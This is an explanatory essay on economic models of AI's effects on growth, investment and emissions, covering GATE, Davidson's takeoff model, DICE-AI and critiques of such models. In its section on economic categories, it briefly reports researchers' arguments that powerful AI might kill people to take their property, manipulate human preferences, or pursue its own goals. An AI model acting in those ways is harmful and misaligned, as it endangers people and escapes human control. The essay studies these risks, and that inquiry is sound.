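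Software efficiency initially doubles in about a year. Doubling the research budget makes software improve only 10 percent faster, and every tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the later growth rate roughly in half. A similar equation governs how much computation a dollar of hardware buys, and both kinds of progress slow to a stop as they approach technical limits. Unlike better hardware designs, which improve only new chips, better software improves every chip already in use.

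Expanding quickly costs extra, because factories and specialised equipment take time to build. If x is the capacity added in a year as a share of existing capacity, then GATE's default settings multiply the ordinary price of chips by

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

| Chip capacity over a year | Average cost, as a multiple of the ordinary price |
|---|---|
| Stays the same (new chips only replace old ones) | 2.3 |
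| Doubles | 10 |
| Triples | 18 |
| Quadruples | 27 |

The 2 in the formula is an adjustment time of two years, based on how long chip factories take to build. The exponent is 4 because Erdil and colleagues judge that the supply of chips is harder to expand than that of ordinary capital, for which GATE uses an exponent of 2. They consider values from 3 to 5 plausible.

### From compute to automated tasks

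The second module turns effective compute into automation. At the start of the simulation, AI can do 10 percent of tasks. Once training compute passes a threshold, every tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do everything at 10^36.5 operations. The largest training run at the start used 5 × 10^25 operations, so full automation takes about 60 billion times as much effective compute. Some of this increase can come from running a model for longer on a task. By default, 100,000 times as much compute for running the model can replace about 300 times as much compute for training it.

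AI also needs compute to perform tasks after training. GATE measures this in digital workers, each of which does as much of a task as one person. A digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. An H100 chip can do about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. With 2025 software, one chip could run about a thousand digital workers on a task halfway up this logarithmic scale, but the hardest task would take about 30 chips per worker. The economy therefore has to divide its compute between training better models and running existing ones.

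### From automation to output

The third module combines tasks with capital:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and T combines all the tasks that people and digital workers do. A, the productivity of everything else, is constant. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that AI can't do become bottlenecks.

How much they limit output depends on where displaced workers go. GATE offers two extremes. By default, everyone moves at once to the tasks that still need people. The alternative is that nobody moves, and displaced workers leave the labour force for good. If digital workers were unlimited and ordinary capital stayed fixed, the equations would give these maximum levels of output:

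| Share of tasks automated | Nobody moves | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 45 |

An economy that goes from 30 to 60 percent automation in five years could therefore grow by about 12 percent a year if no displaced workers moved to other tasks, and 20 percent if they all did, before counting any growth in ordinary capital.

### How much to save

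In GATE, an imaginary social planner decides each year how to divide output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner tries to maximise the welfare of a typical household over time, discounting future welfare by 5 percent a year. The planner also values an extra dollar less when people are richer. Doubling someone's consumption reduces the value of another dollar by 63 percent.

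The planner invests in anything that returns more than r = ρ + θ × g, the earlier formula for interest rates, with ρ at 5 percent and θ at 1.45. The required return is 7.9 percent if consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, and 34 percent if it grows by 20 percent.

The planner still invests enormous sums because full automation is so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and machines would take over most of their work. Automating that work even one year sooner could justify spending trillions.

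The equations are too complex to solve directly, so a computer starts with a guess for every year's decisions, changes them slightly in whichever direction raises welfare, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. With five free choices a year over 160 years, it adjusts 800 numbers together.

### Following costlier chips around the loop

Suppose that expanding chip production is harder than GATE assumes, so that the exponent in the cost formula is 5 instead of 4. A one-year calculation, starting when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, shows how this change affects the rest of the model. It holds the chip budget constant at first and uses the maximum output levels when everyone moves.

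| | Default | Costlier expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in chip capacity | 100% | 57% |
| Effective compute, including better software | 4 times | 3.2 times |
| Share of tasks automated | 30% → 39% | 30% → 37.5% |
| Growth in output | 25% | 21% |

The economy has 21 percent less chip capacity than it otherwise would, but only 4 percent less output. The effect shrinks at each step because software keeps improving on its own and because automation depends on the logarithm of compute.

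But if people keep investing the same share of output, next year's chip budget is also 4 percent smaller. That slows automation further, and the gap in output widens each time the cycle repeats.

The planner can also change the budgets. Spending ten times as much on software research would raise the growth rate of software efficiency by 38 percent, enough to make up for the missing chips that year. This increase would be relatively inexpensive at first, because the research budget starts at only $5 billion a year, compared with $200 billion for chips. But the planner already takes advantage of this in the default run, and each further gain is harder to find. Costlier chips also make AI a worse investment relative to factories or consumption. Total spending on chips could rise because each one costs more, or fall because the planner buys fewer, and determining which requires solving the full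 model.

### The default results

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Epoch AI reported this figure in June 2025 and said it was extremely unlikely to be correct. In the same run, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a summary of the model, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year.

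The results depend heavily on how much compute full automation takes, which nobody knows to within a factor of a million. The default of 10^36.5 operations comes from a 2020 estimate based partly on the human brain, and users can choose values from 10^33 to 10^41. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the highest value delays full automation by about seven and a half years compared with the default, and the lowest brings it forward by about six. The gap between the compute needed for the first new automation and for full automation also matters. When this gap is small, automation spreads through the economy abruptly once AI passes the threshold.

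Epoch AI also tested three more conservative assumptions in the model. In the first, the planner counts only a tenth of the benefit of research, as a company might if its rivals could copy its discoveries. This barely reduces investment in 2025. The second adds a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks. Together, these two changes lower investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. The third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

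Actual investment has been far lower. Wachter and Wachter forecast that five large companies will invest $755 billion in 2026, about 3 percent of GATE's recommended world investment for 2025. World growth would have to rise to about eight times its recent average to reach 23 percent in 2027, and there is little sign of this. Even by Furman's estimate, the data-centre boom has added well under 1 percent to US GDP.

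GATE was right about the direction of investment, which has risen very quickly and well ahead of any measured effect on output. But it overestimated how much rapid expansion raises the price of chips. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which should have cost 18 times the ordinary price by GATE's formula, but chip prices rose by much less than that. The cost of expansion therefore can't explain why companies invested so little compared with GATE's planner.

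Epoch AI suggests several other explanations, including fear of regulation and uncertainty about robotics, but can't identify the main one. It takes the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the model, since investors have strong incentives to notice an opportunity worth trillions. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own predictions.

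### Davidson's takeoff model

GATE builds on a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Epoch AI reports in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* that it wrote the model's code and ran the simulations.

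Davidson's best guess was that this takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, the computation that a dollar buys and the dollars spent. Davidson then estimated how quickly these would grow, adding responses in stages:

| What the estimate includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
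|---|---|
| Rising human investment, in a simple model | 8 |
| Further bottlenecks on that investment | 12 |
| AI that speeds up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Uncertainty about all the inputs (median) | 3 |

The first correction, adding bottlenecks, lengthened the estimate by half, and the second cut it to less than half. An analyst who stopped after the first correction would have been further from the final answer than one who made none.

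The last step shortens the median because the inputs are related. If full automation needs little compute, the gap between 20 and 100 percent can't be large, and developers can cross much of it by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. The range is still wide, with a 10 percent chance that the transition takes less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 12.5.

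Letting investment and automation respond also moved the forecast date of human-level AI earlier. An earlier Open Philanthropy report, *Bio Anchors*, gave a median date of 2053. Davidson used the same estimates of the compute required and got 2043.

| | Davidson's model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI | Follows assumed growth rates, with a boost from GDP | The planner chooses it every year |
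| AI research | AI does a growing share of it | Depends only on the money spent |
| Consumption and saving | Not the result of a welfare calculation | Chosen together with investment |
| Supply of training data | Left out | Left out |
| Delays in putting AI to use | Left out | Left out |

How a model treats research matters most in fast scenarios. In Davidson's model, AI that can do research directly speeds up the next improvement. In GATE, better AI helps research only by making the economy richer, so a software explosion, in which algorithms improve many times over within a year, would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000 percent a year. In slow scenarios, the saving decision matters most. If AI falls short of expectations, GATE's planner can cut investment as the evidence comes in, whereas a user of Davidson's model has to change the assumed growth rates.

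### AI's net effect on emissions

Whether an analyst finds that AI raises or lowers greenhouse gas emissions depends on what the analyst holds fixed. Data centres use a lot of energy, but AI can help a factory or power grid emit less while producing the same amount. Estimates of data centres' emissions around 2020 range from 38 to 330 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Forecasts put the savings from using AI at around 3 billion tonnes in 2035. A study that compared these figures while holding the economy's output constant could conclude that AI lowers emissions overall.

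*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE to include the growth AI causes. In the resulting model, DICE-AI, investment in AI speeds up technological progress and raises the share of income that goes to capital. AI capital causes more emissions per dollar than other capital, but AI also lowers the carbon intensity of the whole economy and helps people adapt to warming, for example through better flood forecasts.

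The model has two main scenarios. In one, AI resembles earlier information and communication technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the century. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent a year by 2100. Without AI, growth would fall to 1.8 percent. The model also projects emissions in 2100 if governments keep roughly to today's weak climate policies.

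| Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | AI like earlier computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Extra output | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| AI computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Savings from using AI | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |

In the first scenario, the emissions AI saves almost cancel the emissions from computing. A study that ignored growth would find a net increase of 1.6 billion tonnes, when the full increase is 14.4 billion. In the second, AI computing adds more than three times the emissions that AI saves, so AI raises emissions in 2100 even before counting the extra output.

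By 2100, warming is 0.1 °C higher than without AI in the first scenario and 0.8 °C higher in the second. To cancel its own effect, AI would have to lower the economy's carbon intensity by about 28 percent in the first scenario and 90 percent in the second.

AI still makes people better off overall. Its benefits are worth a permanent increase in consumption of 7.6 percent in the first scenario and 87 percent in the second. The extra climate damage cancels about a fifth of the gain in the first scenario and about a quarter in the second. If governments set the carbon tax that maximises welfare, the damage cancels only 3.6 percent of the gain in the first scenario and 1.1 percent in the second.

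The effect on emissions is more certain than the effect on welfare. If AI resembles earlier computing, warming cancels 5 percent of its gains under a milder published estimate of climate damage and 106 percent under a harsher one, which means AI leaves people worse off. In the industrial revolution scenario, warming reaches 4.2 °C by 2100, and Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their damage formula is poorly suited to warming above 4 °C.

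The finding that AI raises emissions also depends on policy. With the best carbon tax, an AI-driven industrial revolution makes the world rich enough to prevent all its emissions by 2100, while a world without AI would prevent only 77 percent. Although annual emissions are then lower with AI, warming peaks at 3.3 °C instead of 2.7 °C because the faster-growing economy emitted more in earlier decades. DICE-AI may also underestimate how much technology could reduce emissions, since it limits how far AI can reduce carbon intensity and doesn't separately model discoveries that make clean energy cheaper.

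### What a joint solution corrects

A forecaster who combines numbers from separate studies can describe an impossible world. For example, one study might project that AI investment will triple every year, and another that the world economy will grow by 3 percent a year. Starting from $755 billion in 2026, investment would exceed $60 trillion in 2030, nearly half of world output. GATE rules this out unless people accept a large fall in consumption, because total spending each year has to fit within that year's output. The graph of elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues use can show whether a loop strengthens itself, but it doesn't by itself impose that limit.

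Ye and colleagues calculated the effect of one such inconsistency. They modeled a world in which AI delivers all its economic growth but temperatures follow the path for a world without AI. A forecaster produces the same combination by taking economic growth from an AI study and warming from an older climate study. Under current climate policies, this combination overstates consumption by the equivalent of 1.6 percent of consumption in a world without AI if AI resembles earlier computing, and 23 percent if it resembles an industrial revolution.

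Including a missing feedback can also reverse a conclusion about policy. In DICE-AI, limiting warming to 2 °C raises the best rate of AI investment in 2100 from 3.3 to 3.7 percent of output in the first scenario, and from 5.1 to 12.7 percent in the second. Less warming means less damage to future output, which makes today's investment in AI more profitable. Someone who left out this feedback might expect strict climate policy to reduce AI investment, because AI raises emissions.

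Solving for everything together also lets prices change. GATE has no market prices, wages or interest rates, but the rising cost of expanding chip capacity serves as a chip price. When capacity is doubling each year, adding 1 percent more chips raises the cost of the last one by about 2 percent. That is a supply elasticity of 0.5, the same as in the chip market example at the beginning. GATE recalculates this cost response every year as capacity grows. The model by Korinek and colleagues solves for wages and the return to capital, but takes AI's abilities as given and stops in 2030.

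The best carbon tax also depends on how AI develops, so a government that took its tax from a model without AI would charge too much or too little. Without AI, the best tax in 2100 is $356 a tonne. If AI resembles earlier computing, it is $291, because AI helps people adapt to warming. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, it is $557.

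## Where general-equilibrium and integrated models fail

Solving for everything together makes a model's numbers consistent with each other, but not necessarily correct. The modeller has to choose a formula for every link between variables, including links that nobody has measured. Climate economists have argued about this for more than a decade, and most of their objections also apply to models of AI.

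### Guessed numbers and guessed curves

Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, calls integrated assessment models "close to useless" for policy analysis because they create an illusion of precision. Pindyck had earlier objected, in *Climate Change Policy*, that some inputs are arbitrary but have huge effects on the results. One such input is the discount rate, which converts future losses into today's money. A trillion dollars of damage a century from now is worth $226 billion today at a rate of 1.5 percent, but less than $8 billion at 5 percent.

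Pindyck also objects that the formulas for climate damage have no basis in theory or data. In DICE, losses rise with the square of warming, but a fourth-power formula could give the same 3.1 percent loss at 3 °C. At 1 °C, the two formulas give losses of 0.3 and 0.04 percent, which would be hard to tell apart in economic data. At 6 °C, they give 12 and 50 percent.

GATE has a similar weak point in the curve that relates computing power to automated tasks. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin argue that nothing in particular justifies the curve's S-shape, or the assumption that AI could already do 10 percent of tasks at the start. They also object that GATE uses the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, even trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Both put the chance of GATE's default result, 23 percent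 world growth in 2027, at around one in a thousand.

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Benjamin Golub praises GATE's treatment of hardware and software but doubts that this elasticity will stay constant. For example, an AI that now makes an experienced analyst more valuable by doing routine work for them might later supervise or replace them.

A change in the elasticity could greatly alter the growth rate that GATE's equations produce. In the earlier example where all displaced workers move, output grew by about 20 percent a year as automation rose from 30 to 60 percent of tasks over five years, with the elasticity fixed at 0.6. If the elasticity instead rises to 0.8 over those years, output grows by about 61 percent a year, and if it falls to 0.4, by about 8 percent.

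Golub nevertheless recommends publishing GATE, because explicit formulas give critics "a starting point to argue about". Someone who predicts an economic explosion without a model also makes assumptions about substitution, but readers can't see or change them. This is a good reason to publish a model, but not to treat its default run as a forecast.

### Extreme outcomes

Pindyck's third objection is that we can learn nothing from climate models about the chance of a catastrophe, which may matter more than everything they include. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) explains why more data may not solve this. Extreme events are rare, so a limited record can't put a tight bound on how bad they might be. A forecast that accounts for this uncertainty has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the size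 of the loss grows. Weitzman shows that this uncertainty can outweigh the effect of discounting.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a disaster halves everyone's consumption, a 0.5 percent chance that it cuts consumption to a quarter, a 0.25 percent chance that it cuts consumption to an eighth, and so on. The expected harm depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people become richer. When consumption is already very low, halving it again multiplies the loss of welfare by about

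2^(θ − 1)

With θ at 1.45, as in GATE, each further case is half as likely but only 1.4 times as bad, so the cases eventually add less and less to the expected loss, and the total is finite. With θ at 3, each further case is still half as likely but about four times as bad, so it adds about twice as much as the last, and the expected loss is infinite.

Nordhaus, who built DICE, replied that Weitzman's Dismal Theorem requires both fat tails and strong risk aversion. The example supports this, since the same tail gives a finite answer for one value of θ and none for the other. But it also shows that an ordinary-looking assumption about preferences can determine whether cost-benefit analysis works. According to Grist, Weitzman wanted most economic studies of climate change to carry a warning that their cost-benefit results apply only to outcomes that are not extreme. A similar warning would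 suit GATE, because its planner chooses how much to invest in AI without considering any chance that it causes a disaster.

### More than one equilibrium

A model with well-measured inputs could still fail if the economy has several equilibria. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, at least one set of prices clears all markets. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that even if every consumer is rational, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, so theory guarantees little more than that such a set of prices exists.

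A change in prices also changes incomes. When electricity becomes more expensive, most people buy less of it, but the owners of power plants become richer and may buy more of everything, including electricity. If their extra purchases are large enough, total demand rises with the price over some range, and supply and demand can balance at several prices. Walras's trial-and-error price adjustment need not reach any of them. In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed a model economy with three goods in which prices circle around the equilibrium forever.

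GATE has one planner and one typical household, so income can't move between people who spend it differently. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) shows what can happen when income does move. In this model, AI is capital that does workers' tasks. As it spreads, income shifts to the owners of capital, who save more as they become richer and accept a lower return. More machines also bring more artificial labour to work with them, so for a time the return on capital stops falling.

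The following table puts simple numbers into Caballero's formulas. Returns are yearly, before depreciation, and relative to the price of capital.

| Capital stock | Return that capital pays | Return that owners require | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% | The economy stays here |
| 150 | 8.0% | 9.0% | Capital shrinks back to 100 |
| 233 | 8.0% | 8.0% | Tipping point |
| 400 | 8.0% | 7.0% | Capital grows to about 750 |
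| 750 | 6.2% | 6.2% | The economy stays here |

If investors judge returns correctly, an economy that starts with a capital stock of 100 stays there, because capital earns less than they require until the stock passes the tipping point of 233. For the stock to start growing from 100, investors have to overestimate the yearly return by at least 2.8 percentage points. At 200, an overestimate of 1 point is enough.

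A bubble in AI shares could have permanent effects. If it lasts until enough capital is in place, output ends up at about two and a half times its starting level. Wages rise by 48 percent, although workers' share of income falls from 67 to 39 percent. If investors become disillusioned too soon, output returns to its starting level. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do would also have to predict how long the optimism would last.

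The model has two lasting states because it assumes that owners save more as they become richer. Without that assumption, it almost always has just one. Caballero's figures are also illustrative, and the paper doesn't estimate whether the real economy is near a tipping point.

### What the models leave out

The main models of AI and the economy omit several things that could change their results:

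- **Catastrophe.** *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* lists some exceptions. Charles Jones has modelled the trade-off between growth and existential risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that gradual adoption may be best when harms are uncertain.
- **Politics.** Growth models usually assume that laws and property rights stay the same while machines take over most work. Voters who lost their income might demand heavy taxes on machines, and investors who expected this would build fewer of them.
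- **Financial crises.** When optimism fades in Caballero's model, the owners of capital lose wealth but nobody defaults on a loan. In a real correction, failed data-centre loans could reduce lending to the rest of the economy.
- **Market power.** GATE has no competing companies. Golub points out that firms may invest too much in research if the winner of a race can expect a monopoly.
- **Unequal access.** A model with one world household can't show what happens to a country that can't buy chips.

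*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises macroeconomic models for focusing on the automation of labour and omitting wider social and environmental effects. DICE-AI includes one of these effects, climate change.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that most models also omit the work of checking machine output and assume that cheap output is automatically valuable. Using AI as the checker can create false confidence, because two systems may miss the same errors. If each checker misses 10 percent of errors, two independent checkers together miss only 1 percent, but two that miss the same errors still miss 10 percent.

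Adding a missing part to a model can move its result in either direction. Golub notes that AI companies disregard both the benefits their research brings to others and the dangers it creates, so investment could be above or below the level that is best for society.

### When the categories break

Some critics think the basic categories of economics will stop working. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes four objections in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), all concerning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Byrnes defines as AI that can found companies, do research and learn new skills as ambitious people do.

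- Economists think of AGI as capital because it isn't human, but in most ways it would behave more like labour.
- They expect the market for AGI to settle at some price, and Byrnes thinks it can't.
- They treat GDP growth as a measure of change, although a cheap technology can transform the world without raising GDP much.
- They study trade that benefits both sides, but a powerful new species might gain more by killing people and taking what they own.

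Byrnes develops the second objection in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*. When the number of workers grows, people find new things for them to do, so labour stays valuable. When demand for a product grows, manufacturers learn to make it cheaply, so its price falls. AGI would be both a worker and a product. If its price were high, factories would make more of it, and if it were low, AGIs would find new profitable work. Byrnes concludes that the economy would grow by far more than 100 percent a year.

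Economists can reply that a market may clear every year without ever settling. In the earlier chip market, the supply elasticity S was 0.5 and the demand elasticity D was 1. Let demand at a constant price grow by d percent a year, and supply at a constant price by s percent. The yearly changes in price and quantity are then

p = (d − s) / (S + D)

q = (S × d + D × s) / (S + D)

If d is 30 and s is 24, the price rises by 4 percent a year and the quantity by 26 percent. If s is 36 instead, the price falls by 4 percent and the quantity rises by 34 percent. Supply equals demand throughout, and growth continues as long as both curves keep moving. Economists, including Caballero, have also modelled AI that does the work of labour. Byrnes's first two objections therefore apply to economists who forecast a stable price or treat AI as an ordinary tool, but not to economic theory as a whole.

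Economists who commented on Byrnes's post disagreed about how common these mistakes are. One professor recognised them from conversations with colleagues. Another commenter thought the real dispute was whether superintelligence is plausible within the next decade or so, and pointed to a growing field that studies transformative AI.

The objection about violence is harder to answer, because general-equilibrium models assume that ownership is secure. Jan Kulveit, also an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. An economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, so the conclusions depend on what the economist chose to include. Kulveit thinks powerful AI could change things economists usually leave out. Property rights depend on a state that is able and willing to enforce them.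 AI might become able to shape people's preferences as easily as parents shape a small child's. AIs might also own capital and spend money on their own goals.

Kulveit illustrates the danger with an analysis that ignores ten considerations, each of which could reverse the result. If the usual view of each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent. But this figure holds only if the ten are independent, and two mistakes in opposite directions may cancel out.

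One reader asked which published conclusions fail, and doubted that AI consumers would undermine forecasts of explosive growth. AI consumers would change the outcome on Imas's island, where the machines could produce 10,000 items a day but the owners want only 200. If AIs wanted the other 9,800 for their own projects, output would be fifty times as high, but no person would be better off.

A model can help answer such objections by showing which assumptions a conclusion needs. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* does this for the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero, starting from a basic growth model. Work that abandons the usual assumptions is rarer. An economist who replied to Kulveit blamed this on academic journals' preference for small changes to familiar models.

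### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about its economic effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, using a survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

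Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the "rapid" one, it does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and at least as cheaply and reliably. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the US economy both overall and under each scenario.

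| Median forecast | Growth to 2030, overall | Growth to 2030, rapid AI | Growth in the late 2040s, rapid AI | Adults in the labour force in 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

About 62 percent of American adults were in the labour force at the time of the survey. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 percent. They expected moderate growth partly because of slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. Simple extrapolations omit responses like these, but naming them doesn't show that they are as strong as economists think.

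Karger and colleagues divided the total spread of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would occur. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement within a given scenario contributed 40 percent, and disagreement about which scenario would occur contributed 0.2 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI, not its capabilities.

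Economists disagree about AI's capabilities. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. This disagreement adds little to the spread in their growth forecasts, partly because they expect similar growth in every scenario. Suppose two economists give the rapid scenario probabilities of 7 and 20 percent. If both expect it to add 1.3 percentage points to growth, their overall forecasts differ by less than 0.2 points. If both expected it to add 28 points, their forecasts would differ by more than 3.5 points.

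The method may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. For this calculation, Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of the two is likelier counts as disagreement within one scenario. Two people can also read the same scenario description and imagine different AI systems. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because most participants who departed from the description did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

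The economists who took part in the survey were younger and more often European than those invited, though weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference to most results. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past values.

### Alternatives to a full model

Several other methods avoid some of these failures.

| Method | What it can do | Main weakness |
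|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model, which simulates many separate firms and households | Show defaults, panics and unequal gains without assuming equilibrium | The modeller has to invent rules of behaviour, and people may change theirs when policy changes, as Lucas warned |
| Scenarios | Show how results change with assumptions | They often come without probabilities |
| Simple bounds | Rule out impossible futures with few assumptions | The remaining range may be too wide to guide a decision |
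| Partial estimate with a range | Make the most of one well-measured effect | An omitted response may push the true answer outside the range |

Benzell and Fradkin distinguish between using a model to predict and using it to plan for different scenarios. Before studying GATE, Benzell thought it 90 percent likely that a model of this kind would help with planning, despite giving its headline prediction almost no chance.

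Pindyck, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, prefers a simpler and more transparent approach to climate policy that focuses on how likely a catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. An analyst applying this approach to AI might guess a 1 to 10 percent chance of a disaster that destroys 10 to 50 percent of output, which gives an expected loss of 0.1 to 5 percent of output. A full model would need the same two guesses, and if it reported a single figure of 1.3 percent, readers could not tell how uncertain that figure was.

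A partial estimate is good enough when the feedback it omits is smaller than its own error. Suppose an analyst estimates that a policy raises a price by 10 percent, give or take 2 points. The full answer is 10 / (1 − r) by the earlier feedback formula. If r lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the full answer lies between 9.1 and 11.1 percent, which is within the analyst's range of 8 to 12 percent. Building a model of the whole economy would add little.

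If r is somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the answer is somewhere between 6.7 and 20 percent. A full model that sets r at 0.3 gives 14.3 percent, but the range is more accurate unless somebody has measured r. The model is worth building if it can narrow that range, or if several quantities have to add up, as when AI investment must fit within world output. If r might reach 1, as in the loop where AI improves AI research, no finite range covers the possibilities. Measuring whether r is above or below 1 is then more useful than calculating a central forecast.
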